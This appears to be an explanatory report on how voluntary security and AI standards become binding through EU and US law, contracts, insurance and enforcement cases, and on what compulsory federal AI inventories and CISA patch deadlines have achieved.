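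Whether a company "has" a framework is probably too crude a measure. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) describes an analysis of thousands of organisations by the insurance broker Marsh. Marsh found that, now that most companies have the basic controls, the difference lies in how well they deploy and maintain them. For instance, companies that had fully deployed software for detecting attacks on laptops and servers had significantly fewer breaches. This is only a correlation, but a causal link is plausible. If the retailer protects 590 of its 600 laptops, it can tick the box on a questionnaire, but an attacker can still use one of the other ten.

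### No incident rates for AI frameworks

None of these studies links an AI-specific framework to the number of incidents, so they can't show whether companies that follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001 have, for example, fewer stolen API keys or fewer successful prompt injections. Both were published in 2023, and CIS's AI guides only in April 2026, so companies have had little time to adopt them and build up a record.

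Many adopters also haven't got very far. The 2025 healthcare study asked 69 organisations, in late 2024, how much of several frameworks they covered. The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Organizations Struggling to Shift from Reactive to Proactive Cybersecurity* reports average coverage of only 31% for NIST's AI framework:

| Function in the AI framework | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Govern (policies and responsibilities) | 39% |
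| Map (what each system does and whom it affects) | 33% |
| Measure (tests and monitoring) | 24% |
| Manage (dealing with the risks) | 28% |

Censinet's *2026 Healthcare Cybersecurity & AI Benchmarking Study Executive Summary* (2026) found that 54 organisations' use of AI was still growing faster than their ability to govern it. They had made the most progress on policies and the least on measurement. By comparison, they covered at least 64% of every function in the ordinary Cybersecurity Framework, although asset management, which includes inventories, scored only 53%. The organisations scored themselves, so the true figures may be lower.

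Comparing incidents at these hospitals with incidents elsewhere would mostly test a third of the framework, so a disappointing result wouldn't show that the full framework fails. A good result might be due to something else the hospitals were doing.

The older studies are still somewhat useful, because attackers reach many AI systems by ordinary means. Two-factor login and timely updates should protect the account that manages the support assistant about as well as any other account. But the Israeli firms answered their survey in 2020 and early 2021, before ChatGPT, so their experience can't show which controls limit the damage from prompt injection.

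### The White House commitments

The best data on voluntary AI commitments show only whether the companies that develop the models kept them. In 2023, 15 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

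The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. One of the lowest-scoring commitments matters most for security. The companies had promised to protect the weights of their unreleased models, since a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. On this they averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give the average as 22.9% in one place, but the companies' individual scores work out at 17%.)

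These scores measure disclosure more than behaviour. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, so one that guards its weights well but doesn't publish evidence of it would have scored zero. Withholding that evidence can be sensible, because a detailed description of the defences would help a thief. Some of the 11 also had little to guard, since they mostly don't develop models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to score on two of the three indicators on weights, so the need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the rest.

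The high scores also need careful interpretation. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but that includes full marks for the half that made no models producing either. Two scorers working separately agreed on only about 76% of the 480 scores before discussing the rest, partly because promises such as "protecting children" don't specify what a company has to do.

A company's score does not show whether its model weights have been stolen. Wang and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they note that there is still little evidence on whether voluntary or compulsory AI rules work better. They recommend that future commitments define success and require a public account of each company's actions, perhaps after six months. If those accounts also included the number of attempted and successful thefts, researchers could start to test whether companies that keep their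 commitments have fewer incidents.

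## How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The 2023 White House commitments are voluntary, so nobody can make the companies that signed them publish figures on stolen model weights. A voluntary text becomes binding when someone with power over a company, such as a legislature, a customer or an insurer, starts to rely on it, often without any change to the text. The furniture retailer could owe the same inventory to several of them, each with a different penalty for failing to provide it.

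### Laws that rely on a standard

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to make the system appropriately secure. The Act leaves most of the detail to standards, in four steps:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard for part of the Act.
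2. They draft it, collect comments through their national members and publish it.
3. The Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a "harmonised" standard.
4. From then on, authorities presume that a provider following the standard complies with the duties it covers.

The standard is still voluntary, because a provider may ignore it and show that it complies in some other way. But the provider then has to persuade the regulator from scratch, so most companies will probably prefer to buy the standard. If a provider breaks the duties themselves, the authorities can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

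The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The security standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026 and is planned for publication on 12 January 2027, but the Commission would still have to list it. Until it does, no AI security standard gives a provider the presumption of conformity with Article 15.

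Another route is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements and requires manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A software bill of materials could therefore become part of a company's evidence under the AI Act. The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

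The amendments also postponed the high-risk duties. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) blames the late standards, among other things, for making compliance more burdensome than expected. The main security dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must protect them from attack |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine those developers |
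| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

Other systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The Act also creates a public database in which providers must register most high-risk systems before selling them. In practice, this requirement also starts in December 2027, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply before then. A provider that decides its recruitment program, for example, does too little to pose a significant risk must still register it. Lawmakers rejected a proposal to drop that requirement, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. They did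 remove two fields from the entry: the provider's reasons for the exemption and the countries where it sells the system. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but the public will see only which exemption the provider claimed.

The database won't contain the retailer's inventory. None of the retailer's four AI systems is likely to be high-risk, and private companies that only use a high-risk system don't register it. If the retailer bought a program to screen job applicants in the EU, the supplier would register it. The retailer would have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign someone to oversee the program and keep its logs for at least six months.

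A company with 600 staff may also face lower fines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments extend several concessions to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Their maximum fine is the lower of the two limits. With a turnover of €100 million, the retailer could be fined up to €3 million, where a large company would face up to €15 million.

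### Conditions of sale

A government can also make a standard binding by refusing to buy from anyone who doesn't follow it. One example is the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began to appear in defence contracts on 10 November 2025. Its middle level covers suppliers that handle sensitive but unclassified information, and uses 110 requirements from NIST SP 800-171. If a contract requires that level, a contracting officer can't award it to a supplier that ignores those requirements.

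One requirement is an inventory of the supplier's hardware and software. A supplier starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, including five for a missing inventory. Suppliers with at least 88 points can usually put off some one-point requirements for up to 180 days, but not five-point ones, so a supplier without an inventory fails. The rule covers only systems involved in handling or protecting the sensitive information. It would apply to a model that summarises weapon drawings, but probably not to a chatbot on the supplier's public website.

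Rules specific to AI came later. In section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as data poisoning and tampering. The Pentagon is to build on existing schemes such as CMMC and put the framework into its contracting rules. Because the instruction is addressed to the Pentagon, it binds a supplier only through a contract clause. The framework is aimed at companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, not at every contractor whose staff use a chatbot.

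Private contracts work in the same way, and the retailer already has one. To accept bank cards, it has to follow PCI DSS, a security standard from a council that the card companies founded. The current version requires an inventory of every system component within its scope. The card companies enforce the standard through the banks that process a retailer's payments, and those banks pass any charges on to the retailer.

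These charges can be large. After criminals stole card data from the American shoe and hat retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's banks about $13.3 million, which they took from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, denying that it had broken the standard. According to its complaint, only $10,000 of the total was a fine for this, and the rest was to compensate the banks that had issued the cards. The hotel chain could write a similar clause for the retailer's AI inventory. The clause would need to set the charge for a breach, because the hotel chain might otherwise struggle to prove that a missing entry had caused it any loss.

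### Insurance terms

An insurer can make a control binding by asking about it on the application form. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor login, but Travelers said this protected only its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed, so the manufacturer had no cover for the attack.

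English law is gentler with honest mistakes. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business must disclose what it knows about the risk, including whatever a reasonable search of its own information would have revealed. If the retailer tells its insurer that it has three AI systems, and an obvious search would have found the analyst's complaint sorter, the retailer can't rely on not having looked. Suppose the mistake wasn't deliberate or reckless, and the insurer would have charged a premium of £10,000 instead of £8,000 had it known about the fourth system. The insurer can then reduce a claim in the same proportion:

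£8,000 / £10,000 × £500,000 = £400,000

An insurer that would have refused the business altogether can refuse the whole claim, though it has to return the premium.

Some insurers are excluding AI instead of setting conditions for it. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Under the broadest, a company's general liability policy no longer covers injury, property damage or harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion, covering claims based on almost any use of AI, for its directors' and professional errors policies. Neither exclusion is aimed at cyber policies, so those might still cover a theft of customer records.

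An exclusion gives the retailer no reason to improve its controls, because even a well-run assistant loses cover. But it does make the inventory more useful to the finance director, who needs to know which of the company's activities use AI to tell which are uninsured. Even the summarising button in the helpdesk program could affect what is covered.

### Claims that turn out to be false

A company that isn't required to follow a standard can still be penalized for falsely claiming that it does. The penalties are heaviest when the customer is the US government. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

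MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported in January 2021 that it scored 104 out of 110 on SP 800-171. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The company paid $4.6 million to settle in 2025, and a whistleblower received $851,000. MORSECORP's contracts required it to follow SP 800-171, but much of the government's case rested on the false score.

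The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive or unfair business practices, is the main American enforcer for claims made to the public. In 2025 it accused the web hosting company GoDaddy of misleading customers about its security. It alleged, among other failings, that GoDaddy hadn't kept an inventory of its assets or managed software updates. GoDaddy paid no fine, but the FTC ordered it to run a proper security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. GoDaddy can face financial penalties if it breaks the order, so an asset inventory, which had been voluntary, is now in effect compulsory for the company.

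These cases depend on the agency wanting to pursue them. The software company SolarWinds said on its website that it followed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company in 2023, alleging that this and other security claims had misled investors. A judge allowed part of the case to go ahead, mainly because of the claims about passwords and access controls on the same web page. The commission dropped the case in November 2025.

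The retailer's attestation to the hotel chain carries a similar risk, even if no agency is involved. If the chain ordered the beds because of a false statement about the retailer's AI inventory, English law may let the chain cancel the contract or claim damages.

### A defence for companies that follow a framework

Several American states reward companies for following a security standard instead of penalising those that don't. Ohio passed the first such law, chapter 1354 of its Revised Code, in 2018. Suppose the retailer does business in Ohio, a thief copies its customer records, and the customers sue for negligence. The retailer has a defence if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to one of the frameworks named in the law, and it followed that programme. The frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the CIS Controls and the ISO/IEC 27000 family.

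The retailer would have to prove this, and the customers' lawyers would presumably ask whether the support assistant was in its software inventory. The law takes account of a company's size and resources, so a small shop doesn't need the same security as a bank. The law covers only tort claims such as negligence, so the hotel chain could still sue for breach of contract. When one of the frameworks changes, a company has a year to comply with the new version. Ohio's list of frameworks doesn't include ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI framework.

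Other states have copied the idea with changes. Utah withdraws the defence from a company that knew of a threat, didn't act within a reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result. A security manager in Utah who finds an exposed model should repair it promptly, because the finding could be evidence that the company knew of the threat. Connecticut's law protects companies only from punitive damages, which a court adds to punish the defendant.

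Texas also protects companies from punitive damages, but only those with fewer than 250 employees, which excludes the furniture retailer. The requirements increase with size. A business with fewer than 20 employees needs simple measures such as password rules and training, one with 20 to 99 needs the most basic group of CIS Controls, and one with 100 to 249 needs a full framework.

Texas also has an AI law, in force since January 2026, that mentions NIST's AI framework by name. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the framework's supplement on generative AI, or a similar framework. But the law mainly covers matters such as deliberate discrimination and AI designed to encourage self-harm, so the defence wouldn't help a company whose chatbot had leaked customer records. Only the state's attorney general can enforce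 the law.

### Three state laws for the largest developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the security and safety of the most advanced AI models. All three bind large developers, not the organisations that deploy their models. California defines a large developer as one that has used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and has annual revenue above $500 million. A retailer or hotel chain would be outside the law however much its employees used chatbots.

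California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, protects unreleased model weights from theft and takes account of national and international standards. The law doesn't specify a standard, but the developer must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that promises in its framework to follow a NIST document therefore makes that document binding on itself, which may encourage developers to promise little.

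Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report the theft of its best model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

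A retailer that rents its model benefits somewhat, if indirectly, from the three laws, since its security manager can read the developer's framework before choosing a supplier. But none of the laws would reveal that the retailer's support assistant has access to too many orders.

### The White House accord

The main new federal text for these developers is a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan within a self-regulatory system.

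On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives the terms the White House announced. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce a process for putting controls in place, including ones that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to having minimum standards for these internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, but this wording does not require the review to take place.

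If one of the six companies reached 1 January without an auditor, the failure would be easy to spot and the press would report it. But the accord has no penalties for missing the dates, according to Faisal (2026), *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. A weak audit would be harder to spot than a missing one. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have few agreed standards to check against.

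The government would have to punish a signatory by other means. It could stop buying from the company, although the dispute over Claude showed that such a decision can be contested in court for months. The FTC could act if a company told customers that it had met the accord when it hadn't, and investors might sue over the same claim. Neither would have much of a case if the company missed the date and admitted it. California could have a stronger case if the company had copied the accord's controls into the framework it publishes under SB 53, because the company would then have to follow them. Signatories also face the threat of a new law, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

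The EU has a tool that would close this gap. If its AI Office is investigating a company under the AI Act, the company can offer commitments, and since the 2026 amendments the office can make them legally binding. A company that breaks them can be fined like any other offender, and the office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until it complies. The power covers only certain systems, such as a chatbot whose developer also built the underlying model, but it shows that a company's promise can be enforced if the law provides for it beforehand.

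### Requirements that became voluntary again

A binding standard can also lose its force. From 2022, US federal agencies could use many software products only after the supplier attested, on a form, that it followed secure development practices based on NIST's guidance. On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office cancelled this policy in memorandum M-26-05, saying the process was burdensome and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. NIST's guidance didn't change, and agencies may still ask for the form if they think it is worthwhile.

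The memorandum lets each agency decide how to check its suppliers, but it tells agencies to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. Favoring the inventory over a form signed by suppliers is reasonable, since an agency can use its inventory every day but would rarely consult the form. But a false form could also have supported a case like the one against MORSECORP, so suppliers that no longer sign anything face less risk under the False Claims Act.

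The EU has also loosened a rule in the AI Act, which used to require companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Since July 2026, companies only have to take measures to support that knowledge, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Is legal force worth having?

The best argument for making a standard compulsory is that the people harmed by weak security often have no say in it. If a thief gets a retailer's AI assistant to hand over customers' addresses, the customers have to deal with the fraud, though they had no way to inspect the assistant's permissions. A company that spends money on protecting its customers may also lose business to a cheaper rival that doesn't. A legal duty would apply to both companies. A voluntary standard would be easier to defend if more companies adopted such standards, but only about 3% of British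 employers hold even a Cyber Essentials certificate.

Critics reply that rules go out of date, and SP 800-171 is an example. NIST published a third revision in May 2024, but the Pentagon kept its contractors on the second and wrote that version into the CMMC rule it issued the same year. A supplier that moves to the newer text still has to pass an assessment against the older one. The problem is worse for AI. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the scope of the EU's draft security standard includes poisoned data, poisoned models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The last item arguably covers prompt injection, but none of the three covers an agent that has too much access.

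The EU puts the duty in the law and the details in a standard, which is easier to replace. This is sensible, but it delays the law until the standard is ready. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on some AI standards if the earlier round of comments is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says the bodies will deal with any comments in the next version. Until then, companies may have to follow a standard with known faults.

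In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Companies generally have to pay to read the finished standards. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission should have released several of them on request. That seems right, since a small company shouldn't have to buy a document to find out what the law requires of it.

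The objection that rules lead to box-ticking is fair only for some rules. MORSECORP could report a score of 104 because it was assessing itself at the time, and an outside assessor makes an inflated score much harder to report. A company could easily satisfy a legal duty to "have an AI inventory" with a useless list, so a law would do better to copy the kind of testable control the retailer could write for itself, requiring an owner and a list of permissions for each system.

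Cost is the strongest objection for small companies. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission cost estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The Pentagon expected an outside CMMC assessment, with the annual paperwork that follows, to cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. Because these costs are so close, a supplier with 20 staff pays many times more per employee than one with 2,000. But a small company's data and its access to its customers' systems may be just as valuable to a thief, so exempting it completely would leave a gap that attackers could use.

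Texas's three tiers are a better model than a single rule with an exemption. A shop with 15 staff and one chatbot could meet an inventory duty with half a page that names the chatbot, its owner and what it can do. It shouldn't need an outside auditor to check that page.

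## What compulsory inventories and deadlines have achieved

US federal agencies have a legal duty to list their uses of AI, so their record gives some idea of what a similar duty would achieve for companies. A presidential order created the duty in December 2020, and Congress put it into law two years later. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists the inventories' goals as transparency, coordination between agencies and responsible use. An inventory written for those purposes can help a security team, but it leaves out much of what the team needs.

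### What agencies have to list

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for these inventories. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, OMB told agencies to list AI that they were planning, testing or using, or had recently retired, even if it was part of another product, and to include anything they were unsure about. They could leave out national security systems and most research, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies didn't have to file. Agencies could withhold some entries from the public version, but not to avoid embarrassment.

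Agencies can report 20 kinds of everyday AI use together, by confirming once that they exist. The 20 include drafting documents and writing code, which may explain why the Treasury's inventory didn't mention its engineers' use of Claude. If so, the omission was within the rules. The public would learn little from hundreds of entries about drafting emails, so the shortcut is reasonable for a transparency list. It is less suitable for a security manager, because a coding assistant may be able to read an agency's source code and any keys left in it.

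For other uses, OMB's form has fields for the supplier, the purpose, the training data and whether personal information is involved, but none for the version of the model, the keys it holds or the actions it is permitted to take. If the furniture retailer were a federal agency, it could fill in every field for its support assistant without revealing that the assistant can look up any customer's order.

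### Incomplete lists and late ones

In *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements*, GAO (2023) examined the inventories of 23 civilian agencies for the 2022 financial year. Three agencies reported no AI. The other 20 reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five gave comprehensive information about every use. The other 15 submitted inventories with gaps or errors, such as leaving out whether a project was still in development. Two agencies listed programs they later decided weren't AI.

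GAO recommended that 15 agencies correct their inventories. By the summer of 2024, at least eight of them hadn't done so to GAO's satisfaction. The Department of Homeland Security had sent GAO a newer inventory as evidence of progress, but GAO found gaps in that one too.

The inventories have at least become longer. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses from 56 agencies in the 2025 inventory. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that about half of these (1,818) were in operation or on trial.

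How much the total grew is less clear, because published figures for 2024 differ. Government Executive compares it with 1,757 uses in 2024, an increase of 105%. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives the 2024 total as 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, which makes the increase 69%, although the magazine describes it as more than double. The lower 2024 figure is probably an early count, made before some agencies had filed.

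Neither percentage measures how fast agencies are adopting AI, because more agencies filed in 2025 and the definition of a reportable use keeps changing. For instance, agencies had to list every regression model (a common statistical tool that can be as simple as a line fitted to points) in 2023 but not in 2024.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), one of the newcomers, published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, though it had used AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a program to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk, writes that officials partly blamed a belief that the agency had no AI to report, along with poor documentation and staff turnover. Yet the SBA had an internal list of 21 uses in 2024, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. By March 2025 it had paused or dropped all of them except those it had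 never deployed.

The SBA finally published an inventory in March 2026, two months late, that listed seven uses of AI. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* recommended that the SBA write policies to make sure it complies in future, and the agency agreed. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require the SBA to carry out GAO's recommendations and to send lawmakers a plan within 45 days.

The known consequences of four missing inventories were a critical report, some bad press and a bill. OMB's instructions don't mention a penalty. A fine would make little sense, since it would only move public money from one account to another. Congress could cut an agency's budget or summon its head to a hearing, but a missing inventory will rarely justify the effort.

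### The tax agency's missing tools

The most detailed study of a single federal inventory, GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active AI uses on its internal list in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Sixty-five of the 126 were too sensitive to publish or were research exempt from publication, so the public version could have listed at most 61.

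GAO also found at least one fault in each of 62 entries on the internal list. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked basic information about their status. Other entries were added late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool to spot employees who might misuse its systems, but didn't list it until June 2025.

Some tools weren't on the list at all. The IRS uses a company called ID.me to check taxpayers' identities, partly using biometrics such as facial recognition, and officials said they hadn't known its service used AI. Criminal investigators had also left out several AI tools that gather information online. The officials responsible knew the IRS had AI rules, but not that the rules applied to contractors' tools. The retailer could easily make the same mistake with the summarising button in its helpdesk program.

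One remedy would be to search old contracts for mentions of AI. As of May 2025, the IRS hadn't reviewed all of its existing contracts, which run to thousands of documents. Procurement officials warned that a keyword search could miss some AI tools because contracts tend to specify the result the agency wants without naming the technology, but an official who had tried such a search thought it was feasible.

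GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one use. The IRS listed two tools that programmers use together as a single entry: one translates code into another language, and the other is a chatbot that answers questions about the code. GAO wanted two entries because the tools work independently. For security, GAO is right, since an attacker might get into one tool but not the other. Disputes like this also make totals such as 3,611 rather arbitrary.

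After staff cuts in early 2025, the IRS stopped reviewing the quality of entries and accepted incomplete ones. Its officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none. GAO wants proper quality checks, but partial entries can be useful. At Equifax, the security team would have gained a lot from knowing only who ran the portal with the flaw. A sensible compromise would be to accept a name and a contact immediately and set a deadline for the rest.

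GAO's work improved the list. The IRS started adding entries for ID.me after an earlier GAO recommendation, and it agreed to all eight recommendations in the 2026 report. But that audit took almost two years, and GAO can't audit 56 agencies that way every year.

### Registers that a supervisor checks

Financial supervisors check inventories more often. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. National supervisors collect the registers and pass them to the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets.

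The authorities held a trial with about 1,000 firms in 2024. They ran 116 automatic checks on each register for problems such as empty fields. Only 6.5% of the registers passed every check, but about half of the others failed fewer than five. The authorities told firms what was wrong, and the firms could correct their data before the first compulsory filing in 2025.

In November 2025 the authorities used the compulsory filings to designate 19 suppliers as critical to the financial system, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those suppliers now come under direct European oversight. The data must have been good enough for that purpose, but the biggest suppliers are fairly easy to identify, since Microsoft would still rank near the top even if a tenth of banks forgot to list it.

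Automatic checks can find an empty field but not a missing entry, so a bank that leaves a small chatbot supplier out of its register can still pass all 116 checks. The register is also based on contracts, so it should include a model the bank rents, but not one that an analyst downloaded for free.

American banks keep something closer to an AI inventory. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the OCC, issued guidance telling banks to keep an inventory of the models they use, are developing or have recently retired. They defined a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", such as the probability that a borrower will default, so a chatbot that drafts letters doesn't obviously fit. The regulators revised the guidance in 2026 and apparently left generative AI and agents outside its scope.

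Under the OCC's newer framework, examiners can still ask about an AI agent missing from a bank's inventory and compare the inventory with the bank's other records. But examination findings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how complete banks' inventories are or whether they are better than the IRS's.

### Deadlines for fixing known flaws

The clearest evidence about compulsory security rules comes from software updates. In November 2021 the cybersecurity agency CISA issued *BOD 22-01*, a binding directive that created a catalogue of flaws attackers were known to be using and ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each one by a deadline. The default deadline was two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones.

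The duty covered only flaws that attackers had used, which CISA estimated at fewer than 4% of known flaws, and only if agencies could do something about them. Agencies had to report their progress, mostly through an automatic dashboard, while CISA scanned their internet-facing systems. CISA gave no waivers, so an agency that couldn't fix a system in time had to take it off the network.

However, the directive required agencies to report on the listed flaws "without penalizing those that did not meet the deadlines," according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. In this respect, the directive was no tougher than the rules for AI inventories.

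Companies and local governments could use the same public catalogue, but the deadlines didn't bind them, so they can be compared with federal agencies. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used internet scans by the security company Bitsight, which checked more than a million organisations for about a fifth of the listed flaws. Federal agencies were 63% more likely than others to fix a flaw by CISA's deadline, which from the spring of 2022 was usually three weeks instead of two.

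The 63% is a relative difference. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations 34.2%, a gap of 19 percentage points, or 57% in relative terms. Across all the deadlines, the average gap was about 15 points. For that gap to equal 63%, other organisations would have to have fixed around 24% on time and agencies around 39%, which suggests that agencies also missed most of the deadlines.

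Edwards's 40% figure is the share of all detected flaws that organisations of any kind fixed on time, with common flaws counting for more. People sometimes compare it with the 63% as if it were the rate for organisations outside the federal government.

### How much of the gap is due to the duty

Federal agencies also tend to be larger than the average organisation, and Edwards found that larger organisations fixed flaws faster. The catalogue is probably weighted towards flaws that matter to agencies, because CISA wrote it for them. Some of the other organisations may never have heard of the deadlines.

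On the other hand, being part of a government doesn't seem to make organizations fix flaws faster. Those in Edwards's government category, which includes federal, state and local agencies, were among the slowest. Something must set the federal agencies apart from other public bodies. The directive is an obvious candidate, though federal budgets are another.

A comparison by CISA gives better evidence of the duty's effect. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley report in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies. It fell by 31% among state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scanning service.

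The second group also had the catalogue and the scans, but no binding deadline. For every 100 flaws that had stayed open that long at the start, there were later 28 at the federal agencies and 69 in the other group. If the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate, the federal programme's extra features cut the number of lingering flaws by a further 59%.

That condition may not hold. Goldstein and colleagues don't give the starting levels, and an agency with many old flaws can improve quickly by fixing the easy ones. Federal agencies also had the dashboard, which the other group may have lacked, and CISA was evaluating its own programme. Still, Bitsight measured from outside and found a difference in the same direction, so the deadlines probably sped up repairs.

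According to The Record, Goldstein testified that federal agencies' exposure to listed flaws on the internet fell by 79% between the 2022 and 2023 financial years, even though the catalogue grew. Fewer open flaws give attackers fewer ways in, but they need only one. These figures don't count successful attacks, so they don't show whether the inventories and deadlines prevented break-ins.

### The 2026 replacement

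On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced the directive with BOD 26-04, partly because AI helps attackers find and use flaws faster. Organisations in general had also been getting slower at fixing them. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), citing Verizon figures, reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

Under the new directive the deadline depends on four yes-or-no questions. These are some of the 16 combinations, as Tenable describes them:

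| Can outsiders reach the system? | Are attackers using the flaw? | Can they automate the attack? | Would they gain total control? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days, and check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 days |
| No | Yes | No | No | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | No | 60 days |
| No | No | No | No | Next major upgrade |

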